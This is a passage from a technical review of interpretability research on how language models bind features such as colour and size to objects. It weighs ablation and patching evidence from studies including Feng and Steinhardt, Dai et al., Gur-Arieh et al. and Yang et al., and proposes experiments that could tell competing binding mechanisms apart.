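| m after patching the position of "big" | 3.9 | −3.6 |

Removing the last heads gives the same score under mechanism A as under B, and so does isolating them. Neither test measures what happens before those heads read anything, which is where the mechanisms differ. A researcher who had only the first three rows could say that the last heads are necessary and largely sufficient, but couldn't choose between A and B. The attention weights and the patches at the source positions distinguish them.

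Patching "green" in the first layer would change the answer under both mechanisms, because even in mechanism B the colour starts at "green" and moves to "big" later. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers would have to patch one layer after another and see whether the model's dependence on the colour ever shifts from "green" to "big".

Word order can also hide the difference between mechanisms A and B. The prompt describes the phone as "green and big" but the table as "small and orange". For a question about the table's colour, A reads "orange" at that word's position, and B reads a joint encoding at the same position, because "orange" is the last adjective. The attention weights would be identical, and patching in another colour would change the answer in both cases. Attention patterns can separate A from B only when the question is about a feature that comes before the object's last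 adjective, such as the phone's colour.

Researchers can get around this by asking about the other feature. They could take the vector at "orange" from a prompt in which the table is big and orange, insert it into a run in which the table is small and orange, and ask for the table's size. Both prompts have the same word at that position, so the inserted vector can add only information from earlier words. If the model outputs "big", it got the size from the position of "orange". If it still outputs "small", it got the size from somewhere else.

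Greff and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, in which the features of an object must be able to act as a unit, so that losing the object's representation affects all of them equally. Under mechanism B, erasing the vector at "big" should therefore impair answers about the phone's colour and size to a similar extent, without affecting answers about the table. Under mechanism A, the same erasure would impair only answers about the phone's size. A trained model could fall between the two, with half of the attention on "green" and half on "big". Patching either position would then move m part of the way, and the model would rely on the joint encoding to some degree.

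The abstract says that the heads "search for" features, which suggests that Han and McClelland looked at where the heads attend. If those heads read the phone's colour at "green" when "big" comes later, the model does not answer by mechanism B. The conclusion depends on more evidence than the necessity and sufficiency stated in the abstract, which does not report the attention patterns or any patching at the source positions.

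### What earlier heads may have prepared

Heads in the upper layers read vectors that all the lower layers have already changed. A simpler colour task shows how much preparation the final copying can require. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarizes a circuit that Merullo and colleagues (2024) found in a GPT-2 model, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt lists objects such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asks for the colour of one of them.

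At the final position, "mover" heads attend back to the correct colour word. Seven other heads at that position, in layers 11 to 13, attend mainly to the object named in the question and to the word "color", and they guide the mover heads to the right colour. Nine heads in layers 6 to 10 detect that the same object occurs in both the list and the question, which helps the model locate it in the list.

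The earlier steps are especially important in this task because the colour comes before the object. In "a blue pencil", the vector at "blue" cannot contain "pencil", so the mover heads can't find "blue" by looking for a colour whose vector also contains "pencil". Some earlier component has to provide another link, perhaps by recording at "pencil" which colour preceded it or where in the list it stood. If researchers isolated only the mover heads and left the rest of the model running, they would see simple copying and miss these earlier steps. However, we can't tell from this circuit whether object representations are integrated, because each object in the list has only one feature, its colour.

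A study of a much larger model provides more direct evidence that heads in lower layers build something that later layers depend on. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reverse dictionary task, in which the prompt pairs descriptions with words, such as "small, buzzing insect" with "bee", and ends with a new description for which the model must supply the word. The materials covered 1,854 nameable objects. Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, gave exactly the right word 74.6 per cent of the time after one example and 88.0 per cent after 24.

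Xu and colleagues compared the vectors at the last position across layers. Up to about layers 36 to 40, the directions in which these vectors varied changed quickly from layer to layer. After that they stayed much the same, and the researchers extracted a subspace that the middle and late layers share. If P is the projection onto this subspace, any vector h at the last position divides into two parts:

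h = Ph + (I − P)h.

Ablating the subspace keeps only (I − P)h, and isolating it keeps only Ph. To patch it, the researchers ran a damaged prompt and replaced just the part inside the subspace with its value from the intact prompt:

h_patched = h_damaged + P(h_intact − h_damaged).

They corrupted the example descriptions, the example words or the final description in the prompts. After 24 examples, patching the subspace near layer 40 recovered about 91 per cent of the lost log-probability of the right word when the example descriptions were wrong, and 88 per cent when the example words were wrong. When the final description was wrong, recovery peaked at 98 per cent near layer 42 and was still 82 per cent at layer 78. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

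Ablation did the most damage around layers 44 to 45 and 77 to 78, where the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1. In natural logarithms, a fall of that size typically leaves the word with less than 37 per cent of its original probability. Performance did not collapse, though, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of partial redundancy or compensating pathways. When they isolated the subspace, the model performed nearly as well as before, except in the final layers. The subspace was therefore largely sufficient for the task, but the model could still do part of the task without it.

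To find the heads that supply the subspace, Xu and colleagues then restored the output of one head at a time in a damaged prompt. When the examples were damaged, the heads with significant effects were concentrated in layers 17 to 40. Up to about layer 38, these heads attended mostly to the examples, and beyond layer 40 attention shifted to the final description and the end of the prompt. When the final description was damaged, the relevant heads were mostly in later layers. The researchers suggest that the heads in layers 79 and 80 turn the finished representation into a particular word.

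A researcher who tested only the heads in those last two layers could find that they are needed to produce the word but would learn little about how the model identified the bee. The same could be true of the upper-layer heads that retrieve the phone's colour. This is only a possibility, because Xu and colleagues did not use descriptions of several objects. They also ablated and isolated the subspace, not the heads that build it, so their results do not show that those heads are necessary or sufficient.

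The subspace is also not an integrated object representation as defined here. It is at the last position, and it reflects concepts such as "bee" that the model learned in training. The model has to combine smallness, buzzing and being an insect to reach the answer, but by layer 44 the vector may represent the resulting concept and no longer its separate properties.

Xu and colleagues offer evidence that the subspace contains more than a list of separate answers. They took the difference between the vectors for two concepts after one set of examples, then translated it for a prompt with different examples, using a rotation learned from other concepts. Adding the translated difference shifted the model's preference from one concept towards the other, with the largest effect around layer 44. So the relations between concepts in the subspace partly carry over from one context to another. This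 is a form of structure, but it differs from binding a colour and a size to the same phone.

### From "can" to "do not rely"

The title of the Han and McClelland paper is about whether models form integrated representations, while the abstract is about whether they use them in one task. Because the title uses the word "can", one model that names features in one task without forming such representations would be enough to support it. But to show that a model has not formed them, researchers would have to search every layer, at every position from an object's second feature onwards, for a vector that carries both features. Removing or isolating the last heads is not such a search.

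The abstract's "do not rely" can be supported without such a search, but it is broader in another way, because Han and McClelland generalize from an experiment on one language model to language models in general. Combining the cautious part of each claim gives the one that best fits their evidence, which is that a language model can name a feature of an object without relying on an integrated representation of that object. Even that claim needs evidence from the source positions to rule out mechanism B.

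The experiments on word grids illustrated a gap between forming a representation and relying on it, and this gap also appears in other networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that what networks represent can differ surprisingly from what they compute. A feature can be more or less prominent in a network's internal states depending on how complex it is or when the network learned it. A joint encoding of colour and size could therefore be faint and still affect what a model computes.

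Other models might also solve the task differently. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. found that models in the Llama 3 family contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that what a head does depends on which other heads are active. Han and McClelland report that the heads they studied are necessary. Under their ablation, this rules out an independent second set in the model they tested, but other models could have one.

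Xu and colleagues also found that the effects of their subspace were clearer in larger models, and they suggest that clean reliance on it emerges with scale. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, ablating the subspace did less harm, while isolating it preserved performance deeper into the model. Anyone who repeats the experiment on objects and features should therefore vary both model size and the number of examples.

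### Questions about two features at once

The objects in Han and McClelland's "multi-feature" task have several features, but the question in their example is about only one, so answering it doesn't require integration. The result would be more surprising if it held for questions that combine features.

Suppose the text reads "the table is small and green, the phone is green and big, and the lamp is orange and big", and continues "the thing that is both green and big is the". Two objects are green and two are big, so neither feature alone identifies the phone. A model with a joint encoding of the phone at the word "big" in the phone's description could search for a position that matches both features and copy the object's name from there.

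Separate look-ups can give the same answer, however. Suppose one head searches for "green" and divides its attention equally between the table's colour and the phone's. If each of those positions also contains the name of its object, the head copies

½ table + ½ phone.

Another head searches for "big" and copies

½ phone + ½ lamp.

At the final position the two contributions add up to

½ table + phone + ½ lamp,

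and the phone wins. A correct answer to a question about two features therefore doesn't prove that the model has an integrated representation, any more than a correct answer about one feature does.

Patching can again distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could take the vector at the phone's "big" from a prompt in which the phone is orange and big, and insert it into the original run. If the model searches for a joint encoding, the phone no longer matches both features and should lose its lead. If the model looks up each feature separately and adds the results, nothing should change, because the phone's name is still present at both "green" and "big".

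A yes-or-no question is harder to answer by addition. Suppose the question is whether anything is both green and big. The answer is yes if the table is small and orange and the phone is big and green, and no if the table is small and green and the phone is big and orange. Both scenes contain the same four features, so the model has to establish whether the green object and the big object are the same. One head could find the green object, and a head in a later layer could use that object's name to look up its size. An integrated representation that encoded color and size jointly would let the model answer with a single search, but the model could also answer without one.

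The model can also describe the phone without integrating its features, although the answer contains both. It writes one word at a time, so it can look up "green", write it, and then look up "big".

Such tests are limited because a question cannot change the vectors in a description that precedes it. If the model would not encode two features jointly in the description before a question about one of them, it will not do so before a question about both. A question about both can only lead the model to use a joint encoding that already exists, or to combine the features later, within the question. Researchers could ask both kinds of question about the same descriptions, patching the same source positions each time, to find out whether the phone's colour and size were already encoded together at "big" and whether any question makes the model use that joint encoding.

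## Matching an entity to its attribute by a shared index

Feng and Steinhardt had already patched source positions in a simpler task, where each entity has only one attribute. They hypothesized that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same binding index, and answers a question by finding the attribute whose index matches the entity's. To test this, they replaced or altered the vectors at particular words, without removing any heads, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

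### Replacing the vector at one word

In a typical prompt for the main task, Alice's home is the capital of France, Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model, usually LLaMA-30b, has to find Bob's country in the prompt and then supply its capital, "Bangkok". The people are the entities and the countries are their attributes.

Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the vectors at "France" in every layer with those from the first country in another prompt, for example "Japan" in a prompt that begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Japan". They kept the vectors at all other positions in the description fixed, so the change could not spread to later words there. If the vector at a country contains the resident's name, the replacement contains "Carol", and there should be no match for a question about Alice. If the vector contains only the country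 and an index for the first pair, the model should answer "Tokyo" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob.

The model's answers fit the index account. Replacing the vector at a person's name worked the same way. When the researchers replaced the vectors at both the name and the country, the model matched the new person to the new country, and a question about the old person produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidates. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. This property also limits where the model could keep a combined record. If the model had combined "Alice" and "France" at the full stop and read the answer from there, the answer would have stayed "Paris" when only the vector at "France" changed.

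Feng and Steinhardt also tested position independence. A model might find Alice's country by its place in the sequence rather than by an index. LLaMA models encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Swapping the positions of the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about. A model that paired people with countries by token position would have reversed its answers.

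### Exchanging two indices by hand

These results suggest that a vector has one part for content and another for the index. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model simply adds them. For an entity e and an attribute a with index k, the stored vectors would be

f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k).

They call the rule that combines content with an index a binding function, and this is its additive form. The index vectors can't be observed separately, but their differences can. Over 500 prompts, the researchers averaged the vectors at the second country and subtracted the average at the first. Because the countries vary from prompt to prompt, their contributions cancel and leave

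Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

A small invented example shows how this lets researchers exchange two indices. Let the first two coordinates encode the country and the last two the index:

France = (1, 0, 1, 0) and Thailand = (0, 1, 0, 1).

Here Δ = (0, 0, −1, 1). Adding Δ to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives

France = (1, 0, 0, 1) and Thailand = (0, 1, 1, 0).

The countries are unchanged but their indices have switched. If Alice's index is (1, 0), its product with the index part of France is now 0 and its product with that of Thailand is 1. A model that matches indices should therefore answer "Bangkok" for Alice. If the model instead stored the name "Alice" with France, or found France by its token position, the exchange should leave the answer at "Paris". (Averaging removes names from Δ as well as countries, so Δ cannot move "Alice" from one vector to the other.)

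The table shows these predictions for Alice's city and the measured accuracy on the original answers for questions about the first and second person.

| Index vectors exchanged | Shared index | Stored name or token position | Accuracy, first / second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Paris | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Countries | Bangkok | Paris | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| People | Bangkok | Paris | 0.00 / 0.01 |
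| Both | Paris | Paris | 0.97 / 0.99 |

A model that had lost track of the pairs would score about 0.5, since there are two candidates. Scores near zero mean the model consistently chose the other person's country, as the shared index predicts, and the last row shows it recovered when the indices matched again. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above. The measure compares only the countries in the prompt, after correcting for the model's tendency to favor later ones, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to produce some other word.

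Index vectors taken from one task also worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the indices from prompts with three people and added index differences from other tasks. Differences from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 0.71, and those from a task that listed all the people before all the countries restored it to 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the original task. Random directions gave 0.31, about chance. In LLaMA-13b, points between and beyond the measured index vectors also worked, but the model confused the pairs when the two indices in use were too close together.

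To compare models, the researchers rotated three indices by one position, which should pair each person with another person's country. The rotation worked better in larger models in both the Pythia and LLaMA families, and by this measure only the larger models used binding indices. Small models may also be worse at the task itself, in which case part of the trend would reflect weaker performance rather than a different way of binding.

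One of the larger models was also an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, multiple-choice prompts that listed the options before the text to classify. One prompt might contain "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another the same options with the letters exchanged. Copying the vectors at the end of each option from one prompt to the other, including those for the last part of "Negative" and the space after it, almost completely changed which letter the model chose. Those positions held the same words in the same order in both prompts, so the vectors must have contained the letter too. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, which is close to a joint encoding in the terms used here, with a label and its content at one position. It may not apply to multiple choice in general, since *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) recounts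 an argument that models find the chosen option's place in the list and use it to select the letter.

### Shifting an entity along a list

Feng and Steinhardt estimated differences between indices without saying what the model uses as an index. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that it uses the order of mention. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that final phrase from 1,000 prompts and found the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they were listed. Dai and colleagues call a box's position along this direction its ordering ID.

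They then moved the vector for the first box along that direction:

x_new = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv),

where B reads off the coordinates in a small subspace that includes the direction, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α scales the whole change. If the direction determines which contents the model retrieves, each extra step should move the answer one item down the list. Two of their examples show how closely this held.

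| Steps added | Expected for Box Z | Answer for Box Z | Expected for Box Q | Answer for Box Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

The errors were repeats and skips. Dai and colleagues say these occur because each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay inside one range or jump over the next. Across all the prompts, the score for each item peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. They found similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on code.

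An index based on order is compatible with position independence, because a model can compute that France is the first country as it processes the text and store that fact in the vector at "France". Moving the vector's apparent position afterwards does not change what is stored in it. Dai and colleagues also separated order from token position by putting filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which changed every token position but not the order. Values along the direction tracked order closely but hardly tracked token position. When they inserted strings of "ah" after the first box, the same steps still moved the answer to the next box rather than to the filler.

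In a further control, the prompt mentioned the same objects and boxes in order but described them as scattered about. The correlation with order fell only slightly, which shows that this order does not record the relation between a box and its contents. The model seems to number items whether or not they belong together, and it can then use matching numbers to link those that do. However, Dai and colleagues examined only vectors in the question and did not identify the heads that write or match the numbers. Their work complements the experiments on heads that look up one feature by identifying a tag that such heads could use, but it does not show that they use it.

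### Why counting fails in the middle of a long list

Feng and Steinhardt had seen that indices close together are hard to tell apart, and a long list fits many of them into the same space. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined lists of up to 20 groups of entities, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They found that vectors for the first and last groups were easy to distinguish by their place in the list, but those for the middle groups overlapped, more so as the number of groups grew.

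They distinguish three ways to find the answer. A positional mechanism stores the number of the group, as in Dai and colleagues' account. A lexical mechanism stores the word in the question. To answer what Ann loves, the model selects the drink or food whose vector also contains "Ann". A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because information in the model passes only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the vector at "tea", so the question "What does Tim love?" can find "tea" through the name. The question "Who loves tea?" is harder, because nothing about tea can reach the earlier vector at "Tim". The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea", carries it to the end of the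 prompt and follows it back to "Tim".

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms would lead to different answers after an intervention. For example, the original prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the second "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on the second prompt, copied the vector at its final position into the run on the original prompt, and checked which answer the model gave.

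| What the copied vector specifies | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | jam |
| The group that contains Ann (lexical) | ale |
| The word "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that changes the answer | tea |

The choice of layer matters because in late layers the vector already contains the answer, so an answer of "pie" could mean that the model had copied the finished word, not a pointer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. Copying the vector at the layer used for the main experiments did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer and the prompt had nothing for it to point to. Copying it one layer later did, so the model could give an answer from outside the list.

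Gur-Arieh and colleagues found further support by blocking attention in the small model gemma-2-2b. When the answer came first in its group, they prevented the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, they prevented the word in the question from attending to any of the entities in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. These results fit the idea that a pointer has to come from the list, while the lexical cue is simply the word in the question.

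With 20 groups in gemma-2-2b, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one the positional mechanism specified. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms took over in the middle, and their influence depended on the answer's position within its group. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it was between two other entities. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports the same dependence in models that encode position in different ways.

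Lists with more groups also have more words, so the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of a 20-group list. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups. Length also had an effect when they added much more filler. At 10,000 tokens, positional information was almost absent for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism was weaker.

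The team also wrote an equation for the score of the answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms specify. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The width explains why the middle of the list is difficult. If w_pos is 10 and σ is 0.5, the specified group scores 7.98 and its neighbour 1.08. If σ is 3, they score 1.33 and 1.26, so a little noise can reverse their order. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to the correct group, that group again scores well above its neighbour.

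The researchers fitted the equation to gemma-2-2b's average answers on a task about musicians, then measured how similar the equation's predictions were to the model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Terms in the equation | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
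| Positional only, spread out | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal scores for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

An exact positional account did no better than assigning every group the same score. But letting the positional signal spread to neighbouring groups produced a good part of the improvement, before any other mechanism was added. The removals in this table show that the equation needs a term to describe the model's behaviour, whereas ablating heads tests whether the model fails without them. Because the test puts the mechanisms in conflict, it shows which one prevails and may understate how well any of them would work alone.

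Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the copying experiment in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine showed the same pattern across the list, and within the Qwen family the positional mechanism grew stronger with size. Only two small models, gemma-2-2b and qwen2.5-7b, were tested on all ten tasks, so the comparison across sizes rests on the two tasks given to all nine. The mix of mechanisms can also change with the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similarly diffuse effect in Gemma models when the text described objects being removed from boxes, but much less of it, if any, when the prompt included two worked examples.

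### Belonging together without being stored together

If the vectors at "small" and "orange" both carry tag 1, the shared index links both features to the same table but leaves them at separate positions. The representation is therefore neither a joint encoding nor a set of unconnected features.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes the difference measurable by defining binding information as what a representation reveals about which objects exist, beyond what the list of features reveals. For example, suppose two scenes are equally likely: a small orange table with a big green phone, and a big orange table with a small green phone. Both scenes have the same features, so telling them apart takes one more bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The vector "orange + tag 1" supplies none of that bit because it is identical in both scenes. A joint encoding of "small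 + orange" supplies the whole bit from one position, while separate vectors with tags supply it only when taken together.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms complicate this picture slightly, because a name or a pointer is not a content-independent tag. A vector that contains both "tea" and "Tim" does hold information about two entities. But each feature of an object could still have its own vector, such as one for "green" that also contains the word "phone".

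A task with one country per person has no second attribute to combine with the first. It can show that a model links two items through a shared index. That makes separate storage a realistic possibility for colour and size, but doesn't show that a model given both would store them separately. The coloured-shapes task comes a little closer to testing this, because colour and shape can both count as features of one object, but its prompts use the shape as the object's name ("the square is green").

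Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming". They held one term constant, swapped the indices of one of the other two, and asked for one of those two given the other. The answers reversed almost perfectly in all six arrangements. But the design limits the conclusion, because if both people are from Italy, the model gives the same country whether Italy moves with the hobby or stays with the name. Most tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* also have three entities in each group, and their questions mention two of them, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" But all the entities in a prompt are different, so "Mary" or "guitar" alone would identify the group.

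In some of their prompts, Dai and colleagues put several objects in one box, for instance three in the first box and two in each of the others. Objects lay closer to their own box along the ordering direction than to other boxes. We would expect this if several attributes shared an entity's index, but the researchers only measured these distances and did not alter them.

Two years later, the same group tested several attributes more directly in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). They used texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by similar sentences about other people. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they could read two numbers from the vector at each city, one for the person and one for the relation, and the cities formed a grid when plotted together. For example, Sean's birthplace might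 have (1, 1), his present home (1, 2), and Jose's present home (2, 2).

They then moved the vector at a city such as "Berlin" across the grid and asked for Jose's home by analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"). The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector lay in the cell for Jose's home and fell as the vector moved away. Large changes within the grid's directions reduced accuracy considerably, while changes in random directions had little effect. For the small orange table, "small" and "orange" would share the table's number but have different numbers for the kind of feature. The model could then answer a question about colour by selecting one cell, without a description of the whole table. But these tests don't show whether the vector at "Perm" also contains "Phoenix", which comes before it.

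It is also unclear whether the shared index belongs to the object or to the statement about it. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used the text "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second statement. In all three models tested, the vector at the end of a question about Carol was nearly always closer to the typical vector for second statements than to the one for third names. In lists of four statements, adding the average shift between two statement positions to the vector made the model select the intended statement in 84 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random shifts almost never did. If the index counts statements, it would link "small" to "orange" in "the table is small and orange" but might not if the two adjectives came in separate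 sentences.

Swapping indices could test whether a model integrates an object's features. Suppose the text reads "the table is small and orange and the phone is big and green", and researchers swap only the index vectors at "orange" and "green". If the features are stored separately, the table should become green but remain small. If the model reads both features from a joint encoding at each object's last adjective, the table should become both green and big. None of the experiments described here swapped the index for one feature and then asked the model about the other.

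## Completing an abstract rule

The experiments on shared indices altered the vectors at particular words, which doesn't reveal which attention heads write an index or use it to find an answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that do this while a model completes a pattern of arbitrary tokens. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1 70B. A typical prompt, with a slash for each new line, is

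iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^

In both complete examples the third item repeats the first, which is the ABA rule, so the right answer is "ks". Under the ABB rule the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random and never used the same one in two examples, so associations from the training text are no help. With two examples the model was right 95 per cent of the time. (Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind with seven-month-old infants in 1999, and argued from the results that human cognition includes symbol processing.)

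### From tokens to variables and back

The proposed mechanism begins in the early layers with symbol abstraction heads, which operate at the third item of each complete example. At the second "iac", such a head compares the current token with the earlier ones and attends to the one that matches. It then copies the matching token's position within the example, and ideally nothing about the token itself. If p_1 and p_2 are codes for the first and second positions, the head adds p_1 at the third item under ABA and p_2 under ABB, whatever the tokens are. Yang and colleagues call these codes abstract variables, or symbols, and label them A and B.

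Symbolic induction heads are in the intermediate layers and operate at the last "^", where the model must answer. They attend to the third items of the complete examples, "iac" and "ptest", read the variable stored there, and write a prediction that the next item will be an A. Despite the name, they are largely separate from the induction heads that copy repeated tokens. Across all the heads in the model, scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.11.

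In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the predicted variable back into a token. They also operate at the last "^", but they attend to the unfinished example. With A as the query, they find "ks" and copy it. This works only if the vector at "ks" already contains both A and the token. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the two, as Feng and Steinhardt proposed for binding indices. Nothing has repeated yet in the unfinished example, so "ks" can count as an A only because it comes first. The variable in this task is therefore close to an ordering index that restarts with each example.

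The attention patterns agreed with this account under both rules. The heads in the first two stages also attended to the predicted positions more strongly in the second example than in the first.

### Changing the variable or the token

To find the heads, the researchers patched activations from a second prompt into the original one. In the abstract test, the second prompt follows the ABB rule:

ilege ^ iac ^ iac / yi ^ ptest ^ ptest / ixe ^ ks ^

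The answer is again "ks", and the third items are again "iac" and "ptest", but these tokens now stand for B. Patching should change nothing if the head carries only tokens, but if it carries the variable, patching should replace A with B, which is "ixe" in the original prompt's unfinished example.

The token test keeps the ABA rule and swaps only the last two tokens:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ixe ^ ks ^

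The answer is now "ixe", but the variable is still A. The table shows what the original prompt should produce after each patch at the last "^".

| What the patched head writes | Abstract test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted variable | ixe | ks |
| The predicted token | ks | ixe |

A head that carries a mixture should have an effect in both tests, and so should a patch that merely disrupts the model in a way that makes "ixe" more likely. Heads that have an effect in only one test are evidence that the model handles the variable and its value separately.

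Each head's score is its indirect effect on the logit of "ixe" minus the logit of "ks". In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest heads scored roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction and about 1 for the other two kinds. Yang and colleagues kept only heads that scored above a threshold that any head would have less than a 5 per cent probability of exceeding by chance.

With patching applied to each layer's combined output instead of single heads, the abstract test had its effects at the third items in early layers and at the last position in intermediate layers. The token test had its main effect at the last position in later layers. The account predicts this order.

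Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are causally sufficient, in the sense that patching them shifts the answer in a predictable direction. This is weaker than showing that the model can complete the rule with only these heads working, and they report no test of that.

### How abstract the outputs are

The abstract test does not rule out a more literal explanation for the early heads. A head at the third item could copy the preceding item, which is "ilege" in the ABA prompt and "iac" in the ABB prompt. A later layer could then detect the ABB rule because the copied token matches the third item. Patching this head would change the answer even though the head never writes an abstract variable.

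A similarity analysis addresses this possibility. The researchers built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, combining both rules with both orders of the last two tokens, and compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If the outputs encode the variable, they should be similar whenever the variable is the same, even if every token differs, whereas if they encode tokens, they should be similar only when the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each predicted pattern.

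| Heads | Variable pattern | Token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The early heads' outputs retain some information about tokens, but a decoder trained on one set of tokens and tested on entirely different ones still identified the variable with over 98 per cent accuracy for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. The variable pattern was somewhat weaker when the model answered incorrectly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on correct trials and 0.49 on errors.

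The fit is looser for what the heads read. A symbol abstraction head should have keys that encode tokens so that it can detect a repeated one, but its keys matched the variable pattern (0.62) much better than the token pattern (0.22). Yang and colleagues describe the keys as a mixture of the two. They also tested symbolic induction heads on the rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC, to see whether these heads match the preceding variable, by analogy with ordinary induction heads, or the position within the example. Position fitted better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding variable.

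A second ambiguity is whether the heads represent a variable or a rule. At the third item and at the last position, A always goes with the ABA rule and B with the ABB rule. A vector that meant "this is an ABA prompt" would therefore pass the abstract test, produce the same blocks of similarity and allow the decoder to succeed. Yang and colleagues describe the decoder's target as the rule in one passage and as the variable in another. Testing rules such as AABA and ABBA could distinguish these possibilities, because both end in A. If the heads write only the next variable, patching between those rules should not change the answer.

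Some evidence supports the rule reading. Todd and colleagues (2024) described function vectors as compact representations of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.86 with scores for heads that produce these vectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are essentially the same, and suggest that a function vector can implement symbolic computation.

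Later work found limits to how abstract such vectors are. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested relations such as "is the opposite of" in four Llama and Qwen models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when they came from open-ended and from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, the researchers added these vectors to Llama-3.1 70B as it responded to "salty". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53. Vectors from heads chosen for similar outputs across formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from open-ended prompts and by 35 when taken from multiple-choice prompts. In each model, at most four of the top 20 heads chosen this way were also among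 the top 20 used for function vectors.

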